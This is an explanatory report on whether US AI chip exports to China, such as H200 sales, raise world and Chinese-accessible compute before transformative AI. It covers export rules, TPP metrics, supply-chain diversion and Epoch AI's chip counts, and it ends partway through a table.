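# Do AI chip exports increase the compute available before transformative AI, and what does that mean for national security?

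## The question, the units and the export rules

AI chip exports are sales to buyers abroad of the processors used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The term usually refers to sales by American companies, above all Nvidia, the dominant designer, and the debate is mostly about sales to China. The US government has restricted these sales on national security grounds since October 2022, and has tightened, loosened and rewritten the restrictions several times.

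Suppose a US company sells a million H200s to Chinese buyers. The H200 is an Nvidia chip of the Hopper generation, older and slower than the Blackwell chips that followed it. The number is hypothetical but plausible. Financial Express (2026), citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter mainland China. People disagree about whether such a sale would give the world a million more chips than it would otherwise have, or whether the factories would have made as much computing power for other buyers. They also disagree about whether the chips will still matter if very powerful AI arrives only in 2030 or 2035.

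Supporters of strict controls hold that sales now raise the computing power ("compute") that Chinese companies can use in the years that matter. David Feith, in *AI American Dream*, testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, argued that compute is likely to decide the competition between the United States and China, because larger models, more experiments and wider deployment all depend on it. He also held that China's best AI chips are much less capable than America's and are falling further behind, so imported chips give Chinese companies compute they could not easily get at home. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* traced the original controls to similar reasoning, as officials grew more interested in scaling laws, the empirical finding that models become more capable as their training runs grow. On this view, a million H200s sold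 in 2026 would directly help China compete, and would still be running if transformative AI arrived within a few years.

Others hold that chips improve so fast that today's sales will matter very little if transformative AI comes later. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace held, a new chip in 2030 would do about seven times the work of a new chip in 2026, and a new chip in 2036 about 130 times. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) defended looser controls on that condition. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* added that if the wait is a decade or more, controls may mainly speed up the growth of China's own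 chip industry. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, argued that who gets the most use out of the models matters more than who has the chips.

The two camps disagree partly about quantities that analysts can count and partly about a date that nobody knows. The counting needs some vocabulary.

### Accelerators, training and inference

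An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. That arithmetic is mostly matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together and adding up the results. The calculations are simple, and most of them can be done at the same time. An ordinary computer processor has a modest number of versatile cores. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once. In 2017 Nvidia also began to include circuits that only do matrix arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, performing 64 multiplications and additions in one clock cycle.

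Such a chip can compute only as fast as it receives data, so leading accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. The manufacturing step that joins the two into one product is called advanced packaging. Few companies can make HBM or do advanced packaging, which affects whether an exported chip adds to the total supply.

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, so that the model does better on an enormous body of examples. Each adjustment takes a round of matrix multiplications through the model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* put the number of GPUs that trained GPT-4 at about 25,000 and reported expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions of chips by 2030. If a run on 25,000 chips lasted 90 days, one chip would need more than 6,000 years to do the same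 work. The chips in a run also have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters unchanged, to answer a question, write a program or control a machine. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular model gives a great many answers, and serving them takes many chips. Researchers also use accelerators for experiments, many of which never lead to a product. The same H200 can do all of these jobs, and its owner can switch it between them without telling anyone. A shipping record shows that a chip arrived somewhere, but not what it is used for.

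### Total processing performance and the H100-equivalent

American export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the bureau is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes the export rules. The formula is

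TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically perform each second. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

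The Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the strictest class of controls.

A quantity of chips in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s with the same computing power. One way to convert a chip to H100-equivalents is to divide its TPP by the H100's. The TPP figures in the table come from National Law Review (2026), except for the H20's, which follows from ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated. The H20 is a slowed-down Hopper chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the MI325X is made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

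| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 |

The million H200s in the example thus come to a million H100-equivalents, and about 293,000 B300s would supply the same computing power.

These conversions are rough. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 and handles some work better, but it has the same TPP because the formula ignores memory. Where a chip supports several bit lengths, the rules use the one that gives the highest TPP, so a very fast low-precision mode raises a chip's TPP. An analyst who compares all chips at one fixed bit length can therefore get a different number of H100-equivalents from the same shipment. TPP is also a theoretical peak. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the speeds in Nvidia's documentation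 assume a clock rate that the chip can sustain only for a limited time.

### Three meanings of "total"

People who argue over whether exports raise "total compute" may mean any of three quantities. World compute is the AI computing power installed in all countries. Chinese-accessible compute is everything that Chinese companies can use, whether they bought it, made it, smuggled it in or rent it abroad. Training compute is the part of either that goes into training rather than inference or other work.

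The word "accessible" includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which a count of the chips in China would miss. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains remote access as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically for rent, without the chips going to the customer. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast of January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses.

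An example with invented numbers shows how much the three can differ. A chipmaker sells 20 H200s to a Chinese company. To make them, it uses factory capacity that would otherwise have produced 10 B300s for an American buyer. The Chinese company gains 20 H100-equivalents and the American buyer goes without 34, so world compute is 14 lower than it would have been. If the American buyer would have trained models on half of its chips, and the Chinese company trains on 8 of its 20 and uses the rest to serve customers, training compute falls by 9 worldwide and rises by 8 in Chinese hands.

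The same sale of 20 H200s can have different effects under different assumptions. If the factory had spare capacity, no other buyer loses chips, and both world compute and Chinese-accessible compute rise by 20. If, in addition, the Chinese company had been renting 20 H100s in Malaysia and gives them up once its own chips arrive, world compute still rises by 20, but Chinese-accessible compute does not change.

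Diversion occurs when a sale abroad leaves another customer with fewer chips or with later delivery, as happened to the American buyer. Subtracting those losses from the exported compute gives the net addition to world compute, which is minus 14 in the case with the displaced B300s and plus 20 in the others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires companies seeking to sell H200s to China to certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

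The compute stock is all the compute installed at a given moment, and annual additions are the compute that one year's new chips add to it. A sale can be a large share of one year's additions and, a few years later, a small share of the stock. People who disagree about whether a million H200s is a lot may be comparing them with different totals.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. It is awkward to forecast because it is defined by its effects, so no laboratory test can show that it has arrived. Forecasters use narrower milestones instead. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Others are superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, and AI systems that can do AI research by themselves.

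The milestones may be reached in different years. A laboratory might automate its own research well before factories, hospitals and armies have changed much, so a forecast of the first event can't be used as a forecast of the second. The choice of milestone to represent transformative AI also affects how much a chip sale matters, because an H200 delivered in 2026 might still be running when one milestone is reached but be scrapped long before another.

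### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

The main American measures are these:

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, which ruled out the H100 and the older A100.
- October 2023: the bureau replaced the test of link speed with one of performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of chip, extended licensing to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes, and so stopped sales of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China after the first rule.
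- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and limits on how many chips some of them could receive, but the Trump administration announced in May, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), that it would not enforce it.
- April to August 2025: the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April, changed its mind in July and in August settled on a 15 percent share of the revenue, a deal that TBPN's *Aaron Ginn* (2025) discusses.
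- January 2026: the bureau moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption that it would refuse a licence for China to case-by-case review, with conditions.
- November 2026: a rule on remote access, in force from 19 November according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), required licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule.

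Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) called recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It noted that the policy changes disrupted industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are part of the same supply chain.

Changes in the export rules have greatly altered the TPP of the chips Nvidia can export. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the best that Nvidia could legally export under each set of rules. When the H20 was the limit, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times, the same as under the 2022 rules. A buyer with enough money and electricity can make up for slower chips by installing more of them. Per dollar, the gap was smaller, at 5.16 times with the H20 and 2.57 times with the H200. Both comparisons assume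 that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip.

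## Supply-chain records: is an exported chip an extra chip?

Whether a million H200s sold to China are a million extra chips depends on how much spare capacity the factories have. If every production line is full, each H200 Nvidia makes for a Chinese buyer uses wafers, memory and packaging that would have gone into something else.

### What goes into a chip

An accelerator begins as part of a logic wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has almost 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). This study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tries to work out in detail from public records what Chinese orders displace. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mainly from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron,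 and advanced packaging. Almost all leading American AI chips rely on TSMC's CoWoS technology for that packaging.

A finished chip needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one limits output. If Nvidia had wafers for 120,000 chips, packaging for 150,000 and memory for 100,000, it could make only 100,000 chips, and extra wafers would not increase that number. Two orders therefore compete even if they share only one scarce input.

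The H200 is an older design, but it shares much of its supply chain with newer chips. TSMC makes it on a 4-nanometre process and Blackwells on an improved version of the same process. Rubins and the latest Google and Amazon chips come from 3-nanometre lines. (The nanometre labels name technology generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) According to TSMC, these processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, so it can convert a line from one to another.

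The chips compete most directly for memory. The H200 and the B200 use the same stack of eight HBM3e memory dies, so Nvidia can move stacks from one product to the other without asking its suppliers to change anything. Rubins use the next generation of memory, HBM4. SK hynix and Micron, which together have close to 80 percent of the HBM market, make the dies for both generations on the same process but would have to change their production plans to switch between them.

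H200s and Blackwells compete less directly for packaging capacity, because they use different variants of CoWoS that share only part of their equipment. IFP also cites industry sources who say that Amkor, an American packaging company, packages most of the H200s for China, which reduces the load on TSMC's own lines.

### The shortage in 2026

In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times what the company could make. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected the 3-nanometre lines to run at more than 100 percent of capacity in the second half of 2026, as TSMC moved some production steps to other plants. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reported this estimate and added that SemiAnalysis did not expect the shortage to ease fully for at least two years.

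Later reports also describe short supply. In July 2026, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were still in short supply. In the autumn, TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, though the company had not confirmed it.

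The memory shortage may last longer. All three HBM makers had sold their 2026 output in advance, and Micron said it could fill only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. In October 2026 SK hynix (2026) forecast that demand for memory would exceed supply through 2030. Demand for its HBM was twice what it could deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian report based on Reuters. The company also described its memory as effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) reported that signed long-term contracts covered more than half of capacity for 2027 and 2028.

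Buyers describe the same shortage. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customer demand exceeded its supply of chips, Amazon expected to have committed nearly all its Trainium3 chips by the middle of the year, and Google said that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that demand was "far exceeding supply". She repeated the point in December.

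Chipmakers and cloud companies have an interest in telling investors that their products are scarce, but their customers' spending is also evidence of scarcity. Some customers have reportedly offered TSMC double the normal price for wafers, and by October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Few companies would sign such contracts if they could easily get the same parts later.

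### The net addition

The effect of an export on world compute can be written as a short formula:

World change = q × (1 − d × r)

Here q is the quantity of chips exported, in H100-equivalents. The diverted share, d, is the fraction of those chips whose inputs would otherwise have made AI chips for other buyers, and r is the computing power those other chips would have had per unit of computing power exported. The export adds q to world compute but displaces chips that would have added q × d × r, so the formula subtracts the second amount from the first.

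If d is zero, every exported chip is extra. If d equals 1/r, the gain and loss cancel, so the export leaves world compute unchanged. If d is higher than 1/r, the export lowers world compute, even though it still increases the compute accessible to China.

IFP calculated r from the memory each chip uses. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight, so the memory in one H200 would supply three-quarters of a B200, and 100,000 H200s displace about 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and an H200 performs 1,979 trillion. Each H200 therefore displaces 0.75 × 4,500, or 3,375 trillion operations a second, and dividing this by the H200's own 1,979 trillion gives an r of about 1.7.

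If all the inputs for new H200s would otherwise have gone into B200s (d = 1), each new H200 lowers world compute by about 0.7 of an H200. The break-even share is 1/1.7, or about 59 percent. Above that share, the world has less compute with the sale than without it.

The value of r depends on what limits production. An H200 has one large processor die and a B200 has two. If wafers rather than memory are the limit, and the dies take up about the same area, one H200 displaces only half a B200 and r falls to about 1.14. But r can be higher if exports displace chips other than the B200. By IFP's memory count, each H200 displaces nearly twice its own computing power if the memory would have gone into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and close to 2.6 times if into Microsoft's Maia 200.

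The table gives the change in world compute, in H100-equivalents, from exporting 100,000 H200s.

| Diverted share (d) | Wafers are the limit, B200s displaced (r = 1.14) | Memory is the limit, B200s displaced (r = 1.7) | Memory is the limit, Maia 200s displaced (r = 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +100,000 | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| 25% | +71,500 | +57,500 | +35,000 |
| 50% | +43,000 | +15,000 | −30,000 |
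| 75% | +14,500 | −27,500 | −95,000 |
| 100% | −14,000 | −70,000 | −160,000 |
| Break-even share | 88% | 59% | 38% |

It isn't clear which column is closest to the truth. In November 2026, Nvidia was trying to expand its supply of wafers, advanced packaging and substrates (the small boards that packaged chips sit on), according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. But the latest increase in its supply commitments was mainly for memory.

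IFP's calculation also assumes that the supply of HBM is fixed, and IFP describes the resulting losses as the maximum. The loss of 0.7 per H200 is therefore an upper limit for the B200 case. In practice, supply can increase somewhat. Memory makers can convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, although HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard memory. TSMC can also reassign wafers from smartphone makers. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones would make about 700,000 more Rubins. An order for H200s doesn't reduce world compute if it displaces iPhones rather than other AI chips.

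This flexibility lowers d by less than it seems to. TSMC is already moving wafers from phones to AI chips, because phone sales have weakened and AI companies want all the wafers they can get. An H200 made from a wafer that Apple gave up may still displace a Rubin that would otherwise have been made from it. Capacity counts as extra only if, without the Chinese order, it would have stayed with phones or laptops.

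### Chips in stock and newly made chips

Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. It made roughly 250,000 more between early January and early March 2026 in response to Chinese orders.

The factories had already used the wafers and memory in the 700,000 chips, so refusing to sell them to China would not have freed those materials to make B200s. A sale from stock can still deprive another customer of an H200, but in that case r is 1, because the customer loses the same kind of chip that the Chinese buyer gains. At worst, world compute stays the same. If nobody else wanted the chips, each one sold adds its full compute to the world total.

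Outside China, demand to buy Hoppers looked weak, but customers still wanted to rent them. Combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwells. Over roughly the same period, the median rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. Kress said in May 2026 that H100 rents had risen by 20 percent, according to the Brazilian report *Diretora diz que Nvidia ainda não sabe se envio de chips* (2026). Rents normally fall as chips age, so given these increases, some cloud companies might have bought the stock at the right price.

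That price is uncertain. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered chips at about $27,000 each. Online prices in America were $30,000 to $34,000, but some customers could reportedly buy for as little as $17,000 to $19,000. IFP found only weak public evidence that sales from stock would divert chips from American buyers, and it advised the government to ask Nvidia for its private order and price data.

The H20 is an earlier case of unsold stock. When the US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and components. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed". This was nearly true, but NVIDIA's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) reported that the charge was smaller than first estimated because the company reused some materials, and Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia later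 sold some H20s outside China. So d was close to zero, but not zero, for a slowed-down chip designed for one market. The H200's d is probably higher, because it is a full-strength chip that American companies bought in large numbers.

Nvidia made the 250,000 new chips during the shortage, however, so they may not be extra. In early March, while Beijing was still withholding import approval, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to Rubins. This is the most direct evidence that H200 capacity can go to newer chips instead, and IFP inferred that the 250,000 had probably displaced chips for American customers. About two weeks later, Huang announced that H200 production would restart.

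If no one elsewhere wanted any of the stock and the new chips all displaced B200s, the 700,000 chips in stock would add 700,000 H100-equivalents and the 250,000 new chips would subtract about 175,000, raising world compute by about 525,000. Nvidia would have to make about a million new H200s in total before the losses cancelled the gain from the stock. The first shipments of an older chip can therefore increase world compute even if making more of that chip reduces it.

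The formula also assumes that the buyer installs the chips. An H200 sitting in a Hong Kong warehouse, as many were in November 2026, adds no compute. If Nvidia used memory for it that would otherwise have gone into a B200, the world has 1.7 fewer H100-equivalents of compute while the chip stays there.

### What happened when Washington closed a market

The November 2026 US rule restricting chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers offers a rough test of d for newer chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year. But The Vanguard USA (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported Kress saying that the backlog of demand for chips such as Rubins meant the rule would not affect total revenue.

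By early December, Nvidia CFO Colette Kress said that cloud companies that had planned to serve Chinese customers were largely finding other demand, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says momentum intact after Jensen Huang drama*.

If that is right, d for these sales was close to 1. The displaced buyer would have received the same kind of chip, so r was also about 1 and the net addition was near zero. Barring sales to data centres with Chinese customers therefore changed who could use the chips but did not reduce world compute much.

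Kress was speaking to investors after weeks of upheaval at the company and had reason to reassure them. "Largely" also allows for some data centres that found no new customers. Still, the day after the rule came out, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from about 70 to about 75 percent, which is consistent with it finding other buyers for the chips it is now barred from selling to Chinese-linked data centres. The forecast is little evidence about H200s in stock, since the backlog is for newer chips.

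### The supply clause and the bills behind it

American lawmakers worried that chips would be diverted from American buyers to China before the H200 sales began. The GAIN AI Act, which failed to pass in late 2025, would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. It also had a fair-pricing provision, because a company can divert chips by charging Chinese buyers less than American buyers. The AI OVERWATCH Act had a similar aim and was before Congress in March 2026.

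The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 exports follows the same idea. Applicants must certify, with supporting data, that their exports will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity. The promise on orders covers existing and new orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, which the rule defines broadly enough to include gaming, phone and server processors as well as AI chips. The promise on capacity covers any foundry line that would otherwise make chips on a similar or more advanced process for users in the United States. A separate condition limits total shipments of a product to China to half the volume shipped for use in the United States, which IFP estimates would allow between about 800,000 and one million chips.

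The rule has no method for deciding whether a sale causes diversion, and the applicant often can't know. Nvidia knows what it would do with its own memory stacks, but only TSMC knows which customer would get a freed packaging line. IFP therefore suggested that the bureau ask TSMC and the memory makers directly how full their lines are and who is waiting. Based on IFP's evidence, an exporter could plausibly certify sales from old stock but would struggle to do so for H200s made in 2026.

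In terms of the formula, the clause requires d to be zero, but only for chips meant for use in the United States, which has roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. If a Chinese order displaces B200s that a French company would have run in France, world compute falls even though the exporter has complied. A sale can also break the rule while adding to world compute. For example, if wafer supply limits production and half the inputs would have gone into B200s for American buyers, selling 100,000 H200s raises world compute by about 43,000 H100-equivalents.

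### Can export revenue pay for more factories?

So far the calculation has treated factory capacity as fixed. A supporter of exports can reply that money and advance orders from Chinese customers pay for new plants and better designs, so a sale that reduces the world's compute this year might raise output later. In May 2025 Nvidia valued the Chinese market for AI chips at nearly $50 billion, and China had once provided up to a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia's Blockbuster Sales Growth*.

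The later gain would not have to be enormous to offset the loss. If 100,000 new H200s displace 75,000 B200s, the net loss is 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about 31,000 B200s. The sale would make up for this if it later led to that many additional B200s, or to fewer of a faster chip.

But when supply is short, exports displace revenue as well as chips. A new H200 for China takes the place of a B200 that Nvidia would also have sold, so the company gains only the difference between the two payments. Exports can also raise revenue indirectly, because more bidders can raise the price for everyone. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) argued that Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers and could let Nvidia raise its average prices by enough to cover the US government's 25 percent charge. The revenue argument is strongest for old stock that would otherwise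 go unsold. At $27,000 each, 700,000 such H200s would bring in about $19 billion before that charge.

Even $19 billion is small compared with the money the industry already has. Nvidia made a profit of $65 billion in the three months to October 2026. SK hynix had an operating margin of 80 percent in its third quarter and announced shareholder payouts of roughly 100 trillion won, or about $75 billion, for the year. In October, TSMC described the gap between supply and demand for AI chips as still large and kept its investment budget for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). A shortage of cash does not seem to be holding these companies back.

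Nvidia's sales help to build capacity, though probably more through advance orders than through cash. A factory costs billions and takes years to pay for itself, so a supplier wants to know that demand will last. SemiAnalysis faults TSMC for underestimating AI demand and notes that TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Nvidia now takes on part of the risk that demand will fall short. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $390 billion in the autumn, and Kress suggested that it might pay suppliers in advance to speed up expansion. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) described agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor and further billions for packaging at SPIL, a Taiwanese company.

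Chinese sales played little visible part in that expansion. NVIDIA assumed no revenue from AI chips in Chinese data centres in its forecasts of August and November 2026, while its commitments to suppliers grew by $111 billion between the two. TSMC plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and it has sent teams to the United States to check on data-centre construction and power supplies, according to the Taiwanese news report *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (UDN, 2026). The buyers it checks on are the big American cloud companies.

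Chinese orders have influenced supply before. The $4.5 billion charge for the H20 covered purchase obligations as well as finished chips, and AllMind's *Q1 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call* shows Kress tying those obligations to orders received before the ban. Nvidia had bought components because Chinese customers had ordered chips. This is evidence that Chinese orders filled existing production lines, but not that they caused anyone to build a new one. Still, Chinese demand very likely had some influence on planning when China made up a fifth of data-centre revenue.

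After 2025 such orders became harder to plan around. Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again, Beijing held up the H200, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. A memory maker deciding whether to build a plant that will open in 2028 can't rely much on a customer that either government may cut off. Chinese companies may also finance memory plants without buying any American accelerators. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term contracts for server memory with Samsung and SK hynix in October 2026, some running to 2035.

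Adding capacity also takes time, though less for packaging than for wafers or memory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to deliver. By industry estimates, TSMC's CoWoS capacity is about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) gave a slower schedule, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028.

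Logic plants take longer. TSMC's second factory in Arizona, where workers were installing equipment in October 2026, should begin production in the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). SK hynix expects memory to remain in short supply through 2030, partly because new plants have long lead times.

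Continued orders for H200s might even slow the expansion of newer capacity. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) describes how TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment, which also makes 4-nanometre chips, to support 3-nanometre production. TSMC can't convert a line while it is busy making H200s. IFP sees this as a risk of sustained production rather than of a short run.

The revenue argument therefore also depends on when transformative AI arrives. An order placed at the end of 2026 could help pay for packaging capacity in late 2027, but it probably wouldn't lead to more wafers or memory from new plants until 2028 or later. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the chips displaced in the meantime matter more than the output of factories that have barely opened. If it arrives in the mid-2030s, the added production funded by a few years of reliable Chinese demand might outweigh the early loss, provided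 that both governments let the orders continue and that suppliers build plants they would not have built for American customers anyway.

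## Counts of installed chips: how fast a sale loses importance

A million H200s would have equalled more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 they came to about 5 percent, and by the end of 2026 probably about 2 percent, because the world's total is growing very quickly. People who argue that today's exports will soon matter little are relying on this growth, so they need a count of the world's chips and an estimate of how fast that count is rising.

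### How Epoch AI counts chips

The most complete public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. The institute launched it in January 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It covers accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch mostly estimates sales from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains the method for each chip designer. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch takes revenue from company accounts, splits it among chip models and divides each part by an estimated price. For example, AMD said its MI300 chips brought in more than $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024. At about $12,500 per chip, $1 billion in revenue corresponds to about 80,000 chips.

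Epoch uses different methods for the other three designers. Google buys its own accelerators, called TPUs, through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it starts from two data-centre campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that they hold roughly half of the total. For Huawei, it combines the estimates of outside analysts, whose 2025 figures for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip, ranged from about 300,000 to 653,000.

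Epoch AI converts all these chips to H100-equivalents by their speeds on 8-bit numbers, not by TPP. A B200 therefore counts as about 2.5 H100s, rather than the 2.3 that TPP would give, and the conversion leaves out the B300's faster 4-bit mode. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals, most of which have a top value about twice the bottom one. Epoch is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

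The count measures deliveries, and a delivered chip may sit for weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The count excludes unsold chips, such as Nvidia's reported stock of 700,000 H200s.

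Epoch does not subtract retired chips either. It also omits smaller designers, including several in China whose output totals about 200,000 H100-equivalents, based on figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch's companion database, *AI Chip Owners*, assigns each chip to the company that owns it, so a GPU that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's. It does not track smuggling or the country where a chip is running.

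### Growth of the stock and growth of additions

The January release, dated 8 January in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch's later figure of 16 million for sales up to September 2025. The 20 million figure covers all of 2025.

Also in January, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. As Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Epoch fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter. The figure therefore measures growth in additions to the stock, although the wording suggests growth in the stock itself.

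In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This estimate leaves out 2023, when additions grew about sixfold as Nvidia's H100 reached the market, so part of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from the choice of starting date.

The table shows how additions and the stock can grow at different rates. The figures up to 2025 follow from Epoch's estimates, and the last two rows are projections in which additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

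| Year | Added during the year (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth of additions | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 1.6 | – |
| 2024 | 5.1 | – | 6.7 | 4.2× |
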